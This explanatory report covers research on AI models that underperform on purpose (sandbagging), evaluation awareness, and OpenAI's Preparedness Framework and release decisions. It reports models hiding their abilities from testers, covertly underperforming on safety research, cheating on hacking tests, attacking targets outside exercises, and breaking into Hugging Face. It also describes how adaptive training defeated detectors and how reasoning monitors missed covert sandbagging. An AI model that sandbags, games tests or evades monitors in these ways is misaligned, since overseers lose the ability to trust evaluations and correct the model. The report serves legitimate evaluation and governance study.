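In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both hiding models, and the team found the one it had missed. But training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected on average from flipping a coin for each.

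One blue team and five models are too few to estimate how often such methods work. The red team had also trained the hiding behaviour directly into the models, so the models didn't have to plan it in writing, where a reader might have noticed. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging instead of first trying to prove that it exists. This is sensible for a dangerous-capability test because testers need to know what the model can do, and they also learn something useful if an honest model improves after one example.

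A detector may also look better than it is because nobody has tried to beat it. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fail maths problems whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating an audit. They used a simple statistical check of the answers' wording and length as a detector and scored it by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random answer from the hiding condition as more suspicious than a random normal answer. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

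The check's AUC was 0.978 at first. It fell to 0.560 after the researchers twice revised the model's training in response to what the check had picked up, although the marker still cut the model's accuracy from 42.5% to 2.5%. Even the original result overstates how well the check would work in practice, because it compared answers with and without the marker, and a real tester wouldn't normally know the trigger.

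Probes did badly for a different reason. They had learned to recognise fine-tuning rather than hiding, so they separated the hiding model from the original almost perfectly but also flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models. Soopal and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish a hiding model from an honest one with similar training. These worked on the pair they were trained on, but met the researchers' standard on only one of five new training runs, or two of five when trained with a wider range of honest models.

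Soopal and colleagues also trained a hiding model on 50 correct solutions without the audit marker, and its score with the marker did not recover. In a small earlier test, training on examples that included the marker had recovered 20 percentage points. The difference may explain why one example was enough in the game between the two teams, where the example matched the conditions in which the models underperformed. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that training on examples from other tasks didn't work. Testers should therefore use training examples that are as much like the test as possible.

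### Reading the model's reasoning

A model that intends to fail a test may write this in its reasoning before it answers. To check how far testers can rely on that, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform. Its score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. This was still above the 25% expected from guessing, so checking for scores below chance would not have detected the underperformance.

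A second AI system then checked the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging on the questions the model had got wrong only when told to underperform. When OpenAI had also told the model to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the failures, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

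The experiment shows that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag without getting caught, but not that it tends to do so. In one version, OpenAI told the model to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide anything. The monitor caught about as many failures on the weapons questions as it did when the prompt didn't mention monitoring.

### Evaluation awareness

A model has to recognise a test before it can choose to do badly on it. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be undergoing a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the highest reasoning effort.

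Researchers can also measure how often a model labels test conversations as tests and compare that with how often it mislabels real ones. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's standard tests 99.72% of the time. OpenAI then tried a more realistic method called deployment simulation, in which a model writes the next reply in a conversation taken from real use. GPT-5.2 labeled these simulated conversations as tests 5.12% of the time, about as often as it mislabeled real traffic (5.38%).

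A third approach is to measure how realistic the test is. In simulated coding work with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI showed pairs of records, one real and one simulated, to another model and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra still mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

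Counting remarks probably underestimates how often models notice tests, because a model can notice one without writing it down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A remark also doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. OpenAI therefore separately counts cases where a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored seems to have led to its action, though it admits that this relies on interpreting the reasoning and can't establish what caused the action.

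### Why awareness matters more for tests of conduct

If a model recognises a test and avoids attacking a computer it was told to leave alone, it may have behaved well only because it expected someone to be watching. The result is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary use. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because the model so often suspected a test and the testing period was short.

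Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model suspects its surroundings are fake. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it appeared to have internet access, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets outside the exercise. The model often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked only when it correctly believed they were, the attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

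Knowing that it is being tested undermines a capability test much less when the model passes, because that knowledge can't give it the skill to write a working exploit. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have failed on purpose. To do that, it needs a reason to do badly and enough skill to fail convincingly, as well as awareness of the test. According to Kumari, Anthropic has suggested that a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

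Gaming a capability test can also raise a model's score, as with the cheating in AISI's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, in November 2026 with test results on both capability and conduct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In OpenAI's separate conduct test, the model avoided forbidden targets in 99.93% of runs, or 100% when it had safety instructions.

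ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber* gives 94.49% as the earlier model's figure on the same test of conduct. It also reports that Fouad Matin, OpenAI's head of cyber preparedness, said at a press conference covered by The Verge that the model does what users ask more than 99% of the time. He acknowledged that evaluation awareness was still a concern. That concern applies mainly to the 99.93% figure. The ExploitGym score could be too high if the model cheated, or too low if it held back, but recognising the test would not by itself have produced the exploits.

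According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI said in December that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Besides running fixed tests, the company monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. These checks are most useful for judging how a model behaves. Monitoring a model's work will not show whether it can build an exploit if that work never requires one.

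### Whether current models underperform on purpose

Sceptics can point out that the best-known demonstrations of sandbagging were set up to produce it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI to earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes two of them. In one, which the paper credits with coining the term, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions whose right answers might be dangerous. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model then did worse, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

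The second experiment is better evidence of sandbagging, because the model worked out for itself that it should fail. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to fail, and developers' tests don't normally include either. The experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so when they aren't given such a goal and reason.

High scores are further evidence against widespread sandbagging. A model sandbagging to look harmless would not get 100% on ExploitBench or take over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Models from the same company also cheated on AISI's hacking tests to get higher scores, the opposite of sandbagging. This evidence is strong for cybersecurity but doesn't rule out selective sandbagging in another field, such as biology, where GPT-6.2 Astra's results were mixed and Zvi Mowshowitz suspected sandbagging.

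Others argue that researchers haven't seen much sandbagging because they are bad at finding it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging. If a detector that catches 10% of cases and never gives a false alarm finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. With a detector that catches 99% of cases, it would fall to about 0.05%. The experiments with GPT-6 Astra suggest that monitors of its reasoning are much closer to the weak detector than to the strong one when the model tries to avoid detection.

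AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. For example, GPT-6 Astra can do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. In AISI's tests without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve about half of the maths problems that take people 31 minutes, while the equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The 31-minute figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

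The evidence on unprompted underperformance also changed within a few months. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September and found no cases of the model sabotaging AI safety research without being told to. In November, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported evidence that the model was doing worse on such tasks than it could, without making this obvious. A model that holds back on research tasks may not hold back on tests of dangerous capabilities, but this evidence makes it harder to assume that current models underperform only when told to.

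Deliberate underperformance seems unlikely to explain most low scores today, since weak elicitation and refusals are common and well documented. It is a more serious possibility when a model scores just below a level that would trigger stronger safeguards, especially if its scores on related tests are much higher. Testers can reduce the risk by training the model on a few correct examples before they accept a low score. Taylor and colleagues tried this only on questions with clear right answers, so it is less certain to work on a long, open-ended task such as attacking a company's network.

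## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 and its revision

A score just below a trigger level looks suspicious only because the company has promised to act on scores above it. The promise is usually based on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer commits in advance to certain safeguards. For example, a company might promise to protect model weights better before releasing any model that can write exploits for well-defended software, and then choose test scores that would indicate this ability. If a model reaches those scores, the company has to provide the protection, delay the release or break its promise. Without the promise, managers who want to release the model could decide that a high score is less worrying than it looks.

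A threshold is usually described in words, such as "lets a beginner make a known weapon", and no test measures that directly. Someone has to judge whether a model's scores show that it meets the description, so the result depends heavily on the exact wording and on who judges.

### The Preparedness team and its first framework

In October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness. The team would do the research and monitoring behind a new set of rules for dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI divided these risks into four categories and gave each one four levels. "Low" means that the risk is not yet a significant problem. The other levels, in shortened form, are:

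| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example by a factor of two | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Develops exploits for unknown flaws in all software by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Helps experts make a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or lets anyone with basic training make a weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone at all make a known one, or does the whole job through connected equipment |
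| Persuasion | As persuasive as typical human writing | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and replicates with minimal instruction, steals its own weights, or does AI research with no human help |

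OpenAI described the categories as a minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A model that reached a level in any one category triggered the matching commitments. OpenAI admitted that the levels were speculative. Some would also have been very hard to test. Testers can check whether a model halves the time an attacker needs, but OpenAI never explained what a country-wide change agent was or how to measure one.

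### Testing with and without safeguards

OpenAI planned to run the same tests on each model both without and with safeguards. The score without safeguards, called the pre-mitigation score, would determine how well OpenAI had to protect the model against theft. The score with safeguards, called the post-mitigation score, would determine whether OpenAI could release the model or continue developing it.

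For the pre-mitigation score, the testers would use carefully written prompts and fine-tune the model for the misuse they were testing. OpenAI called this the "worst known case". ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, so this was a much stricter standard than OpenAI had applied nine months earlier. It still left out any technique that somebody might discover after the test.

OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, with a new round whenever effective compute more than doubled or somebody made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips:

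effective compute = computing used × gain in efficiency

If a company uses 1.5 times as much computing, and new methods make that computing 1.4 times as productive, its effective compute is 2.1 times what it was and it has to test again. It would run about six rounds of tests on the way to a model with 100 times the effective compute of the last one, since six doublings give a factor of 64.

The team would enter the results on a scorecard. OpenAI published a sample with made-up ratings and "X%" in place of results. The sample rates persuasion and model autonomy as medium before mitigation and low afterwards, and the other categories as low both before and after. In one entry, a model with extensive scaffolding succeeds in buying server space more than X% of the time, but fails once its safeguards are on.

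Readers could see what kinds of test OpenAI had in mind, but not what score would count as high. Some of the sample's evidence was also weak. Its low rating in biology rested on people doing no better with GPT and a search engine than with a search engine alone, a comparison close to the one in OpenAI's trial of January 2024. A company could get a low rating on such a test by recruiting too few people to detect a difference.

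### What OpenAI promised to do

The post-mitigation level set two limits:

| Highest post-mitigation level | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | Only work that improves safety |

OpenAI could still release a model rated high-risk before mitigation if safeguards lowered the rating to medium. These safeguards could include having the model refuse some requests, removing hazardous material from its training data, or giving access only to trusted customers. OpenAI also had to secure a model against theft if it reached, or was forecast to reach, high risk before mitigation. If a model was rated critical, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

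The post-mitigation score was the weakest part of the scheme. A model that refused dangerous requests could score "low" even though anyone who bypassed the refusals could still use its full ability. OpenAI partly anticipated this problem, since it also planned to look for the worst known case with the safeguards on. In 2025 it called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and stopped relying on it.

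### Who decides

Under the beta framework, the Preparedness team would run the tests and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of people from across the company. The SAG would assess the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. The company's leaders appointed the SAG's members and could make decisions without consulting it.

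OpenAI described how this would work for a newly trained model that turned out to be very persuasive:

1. The Preparedness team's tests raise the model's pre-mitigation level in persuasion to high, and the team reports this with its evidence.
2. The SAG's chair accepts the evidence. OpenAI now can't release the model until safeguards bring it down to medium, and has to protect it from likely thieves, such as foreign disinformation groups.
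3. The team works out a set of safeguards with other departments. The SAG agrees to the plan, and its chair sends it to the company's leaders, with copies of everything to the board.
4. The leaders approve the plan and the board doesn't overrule them.
5. The team keeps testing both versions. The model stays at high without safeguards and medium with them, an outside auditor confirms this, and OpenAI releases the model.

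In a second example, the team discovers a much better way to prompt its models and now forecasts that a model still in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI has to stop developing that model until safeguards can keep its risk at high or below.

Everyone agrees at every step in both examples. If the chief executive rejected the SAG's advice, only the board could stop the release. OpenAI also made the outside audit conditional on finding qualified and effective auditors.

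### The revision of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped low and medium, neither of which had triggered any commitment, because they had played no part in its decisions. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

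A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

OpenAI also set five criteria for the abilities it would track. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and split up model autonomy. It tracks self-improvement, but made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. Nuclear and radiological weapons also became a research category, partly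 because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information.

Moving replication changed the framework's written rules considerably. The beta rated a model that could survive and copy itself with minimal instruction as critical, which would have barred OpenAI from developing it further without safeguards that lowered the risk level. Version 2 has no separate threshold for this ability, which ARC tested for in 2023.

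Sandbagging is another research category. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Both responses require OpenAI to notice the sandbagging, and its later experiments with GPT-6 Astra suggest that it might fail to do so.

### How wording moves a threshold

Some of the largest changes are in the definitions:

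| Threshold | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, cybersecurity | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
| High, biology | Better help than existing resources | Better help than the tools of 2021 | Easier to reach as other tools improve |
| High, biology | An expert could develop a new threat | Removed | Harder to reach |
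| Critical, biology | Anyone could make a known weapon | Removed | Harder to reach |
| Critical, AI research | Research with no human help, such as doubling computing efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast for several months | Harder to reach |

Read literally, the old cybersecurity wording would exclude a model if a single program resisted it. The revised wording, "many", is more useful, though OpenAI did not say how many. When OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, its evidence included new exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Those results could not have shown that Astra could break all software, so under the 2023 wording OpenAI would have had to rely on the other criterion for Critical, devising and carrying out new kinds of attack, which is the same in both versions.

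In biology, the fixed baseline stops the threshold from drifting upwards as free chatbots improve.

The deletions made the framework less strict. Under the 2023 version, a model that could guide a complete beginner to a known biological weapon would have been rated Critical. Version 2 would rate it only High, because Critical now requires a new kind of threat. OpenAI could therefore keep developing the model and could release it with adequate safeguards. OpenAI does not mention this in its list of changes.

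The new threshold for AI research has a different problem, which is that part of it can be met only after the rapid progress has happened. OpenAI's example of progress at five times the 2024 rate is going from its o1 model to its o3 in four weeks, a step that would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate. If that pace had to last three months before it counted, OpenAI would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the superhuman research agent is supposed to give earlier warning.

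### Measuring capabilities under version 2

OpenAI now aims to measure what the attacker in its threat model could get from the model it plans to release. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They tailor the tests to the access attackers would have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights.

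That is a weaker commitment than the beta's, which called for fine-tuning for each kind of misuse. It makes sense for customers who can use the model only through OpenAI's servers, but it could underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do. OpenAI also replaced the rule about doubling effective compute. It now tests any planned release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover, as well as major agents for internal use. It tests models during development if its forecasts suggest they could pose a severe risk before release.

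Most of the tests are automated, because OpenAI was releasing models more often. Each has a score, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, then check the automated results.

OpenAI wants the tests to have high precision, meaning that most alarms are correct, and high recall, meaning that the tests catch most models that are over the threshold. Suppose 10 of a company's models are over the threshold. If a test flags 12 models and is right about 9 of them, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Lowering the score that triggers an alarm would catch more models over the threshold but also flag more that are under it. Nobody knows for certain which models are over a threshold, so OpenAI can only estimate these figures.

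A score above the trigger isn't decisive, because the SAG considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The SAG can therefore disregard a faulty test or act on a worrying pattern in low scores. This discretion also makes it easier for a company in a hurry to explain away a high score.

### When a competitor is less careful

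Version 2 also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The argument for this rule is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if attackers can use an equally capable model elsewhere, while still hindering legitimate users. But one careless company could lower everybody's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a competitor's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the competitor, and other companies with the same rule could follow. The main protection against this is the requirement not to increase overall risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether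 it has met that requirement.

The rule is also in tension with the 2021 baseline. OpenAI ignores recent competing models when it assesses its own model's capabilities, but considers them when it decides how much protection that model needs. This is defensible because the two questions are different, but a model could be well over a threshold and still get weaker safeguards.

### Praise and criticism

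AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised version 2 for its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also welcomed the attention to models that might misbehave while OpenAI uses them internally, which it said the beta had covered in one "extremely frustrating" sentence. But it judged the new framework underspecified and inadequate overall, especially on misaligned models. OpenAI does not commit to any level of confidence in its safeguards, so AI Lab Watch did not consider the document much of a commitment.

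*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), by contrast, describes version 2 as setting stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. The framework lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that a model is safe, such as that users can't get round its refusals or that monitoring will catch them in time, and ways to test each claim. That is an improvement on running the same test twice, but AI Lab Watch is right that OpenAI gives no standard for passing. For example, the framework doesn't say whether safeguards are good enough if red teamers break them after 200 hours of work.

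The removal of persuasion was also controversial. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to ban political manipulation in its products and investigate misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the beta's critical level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. His objection seems strongest at that level, because such a model could persuade people to cause the physical harms that OpenAI still tracks.

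A similar category, harmful manipulation, returned in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has risk tiers for this category and for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

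### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the beta of OpenAI's framework. The two companies' approaches have since grown more alike. OpenAI noted that the reports on capabilities and safeguards in version 2 of its framework parallel Anthropic's. In biology, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is very close to OpenAI's definition of High.

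Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

The early frameworks differed in how often the companies would test. OpenAI planned a new round of tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would run about six rounds, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two.

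The companies also differ on when to stop developing a model. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical capability level until the company has defined adequate safeguards. Anthropic similarly promised to stop training if its safeguards fell short, but dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on.

### The rewrite announced in 2026

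OpenAI had expected to update version 2 before any of its models reached Critical. Before it had done so, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let other work continue.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework and needed a broader approach. One reason was the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased model. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Version 2 of the framework ties most of its tests and safeguards to releases, so it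 was poorly suited to a model that did harm during testing.

OpenAI's later statements suggest that it wants to rely more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce this kind of documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that the company was working on a framework for doing so. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before its public release. Under this approach, even if no test result has crossed a threshold, the company has to argue that the model is safe.

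No third version of the framework had appeared by early December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

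## How developers have used the results to decide on releases

A company can defend a release by arguing that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm. If the model is too capable for that argument to hold, the company can argue that its safeguards will keep people from using the dangerous ability. OpenAI moved from relying mainly on the first argument to relying mainly on the second between 2025 and 2026, as its models reached one threshold after another.

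### Arguing that a model isn't capable enough

A company that justifies a release by pointing out that the model failed a dangerous-capability test is making several assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list them and ask which ones a company could defend. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of very capable AI.

When a model fails the proxy tasks for a dangerous activity, testers conclude that it can't do the activity itself. This follows only if the activity requires the skills that the proxy tasks test. A model that can't write exploits, for example, might still get into a company's network by tricking an employee into giving it a password.

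Companies also have to decide whether they can safely train the next model, which nobody can test yet. They look for a simpler ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop if they find it. This assumes that they know the threats, that the simpler ability will appear first, and that they will have time to act before the dangerous one appears.

Barnett and Thiergart think a company could identify the threats from human attackers with enough help from specialists, though threats from attackers with a government's resources would be harder to identify. They see no way to be sure of identifying the threats from a model that acts by itself, because it may notice a route to harm that no person has thought of. OpenAI consults widely to identify threats. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, and detailed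 scenarios for different kinds of attacker. This helps with human attackers but much less with models that act by themselves, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Some abilities seem to come in a fixed order. Barnett and Thiergart expect a model to manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But researchers don't understand how abilities arise well enough to show that a particular warning sign must come first. OpenAI responds by watching for several signs and replacing tests that turn out to be poor. For its Critical level in biology, it now has four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. It retired two older tests, partly because some versions of the model had used a label in the test's software to work out how many answers were correct. Several tests are better than one, but all four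 measure prediction, so they could all miss a model that is dangerous in some other way.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the warning sign will appear early enough for a test to catch it before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two could appear together if both depend on the same skill. Even if there is a gap, the company has to run a test during it. If the dangerous ability appears at three times the effective compute of the warning sign, a company that tests at every doubling is certain to run a test in the gap, while one that tests at every fourfold increase has about a 79% chance (log 3 / log 4), assuming the timing is otherwise random. If the gap is only 1.5-fold, the chances fall to about 58% with tests at every doubling and 29% with tests at every fourfold increase.

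Developers answer that they start building safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and about six months later, by 7 August, it could no longer rule out Critical in the model it was developing. It had strengthened its safeguards with each release in between, but they weren't ready, so it had to pause some of its work.

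Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify these assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. Stating the assumptions would take companies little effort and would help outsiders judge a release. But Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions, so the requirement to stop could halt development now.

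### Ratings based on what OpenAI could not rule out

In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High level in biology. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools, and treated it as High in biology. The company had no definite evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but it couldn't rule this out.

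After this change, an unclear result meant the company had to add safeguards, whereas under the earlier argument it could release the model without special protection. The safeguards lead the model to refuse some legitimate questions from biologists, which seems acceptable if the alternative is a small chance of a very large number of deaths.

OpenAI was still using this reasoning in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology. It set a trigger score for each of its four tests, based on how well experts did:

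| Test | Trigger | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, without answer options | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four triggers when refusals counted as correct answers. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, and it acknowledges that laboratory studies could still change its conclusion. Its caution makes sense, partly because the triggers are a strange measure of the danger. The High level concerns help for beginners, and a model can teach beginners without outperforming most experts.

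For more advanced abilities, OpenAI still relied on the model falling short in tests. Astra stayed below the trigger on all four tests for the Critical level in biology, so OpenAI concluded that the model didn't need Critical safeguards in that category. OpenAI found the triggers hard to set, and called them preliminary after consulting 14 outside experts on three of them. In AI research, Astra found the cause of about 32 of 41 real failures in OpenAI's experiments, which was also below the trigger for High. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in that category less than three months later.

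### From missing abilities to working safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on the argument that its models lacked dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. That month it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed in March as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level.

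The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. It argued that the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by GPT-5.3-Codex itself, such as deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but, according to Fortune (2026), also called the wording "ambiguous".

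OpenAI held that these safeguards applied only to a model that could also work by itself for long periods, which it thought GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It was therefore still relying on the model lacking an ability, though a different one. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the model lacks it, because OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy to its research categories in 2025 and set no threshold for it.

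Once a company acknowledges that a model has a dangerous capability, it can no longer use capability test results to justify releasing the model. It needs evidence that attackers can't bypass the model's refusals, that the company's filters catch what the refusals miss, and that the company can stop the model if the model does something harmful on its own.

### GPT-6 Astra, July to September 2026

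The Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to consider these questions before it had finished Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. The incident involved two models other than Astra: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

In late July, critics Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model already seemed to meet the definition of Critical. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before continuing. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical.

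OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its security. Then, on the night of 6 August, it concluded from new tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. It announced this the next day and imposed restrictions straight away. It isolated Astra's test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights more strongly, and paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules.

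By 18 August, OpenAI was also monitoring Astra whenever it was used with tools. Software checked the model's internal activity at each step and passed anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert was among the most serious, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

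OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The main evidence came from tests in which its specialists had Astra attack real, well-protected software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the software's source code and ordinary research tools, but no suggestions for how to proceed. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's permissions and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

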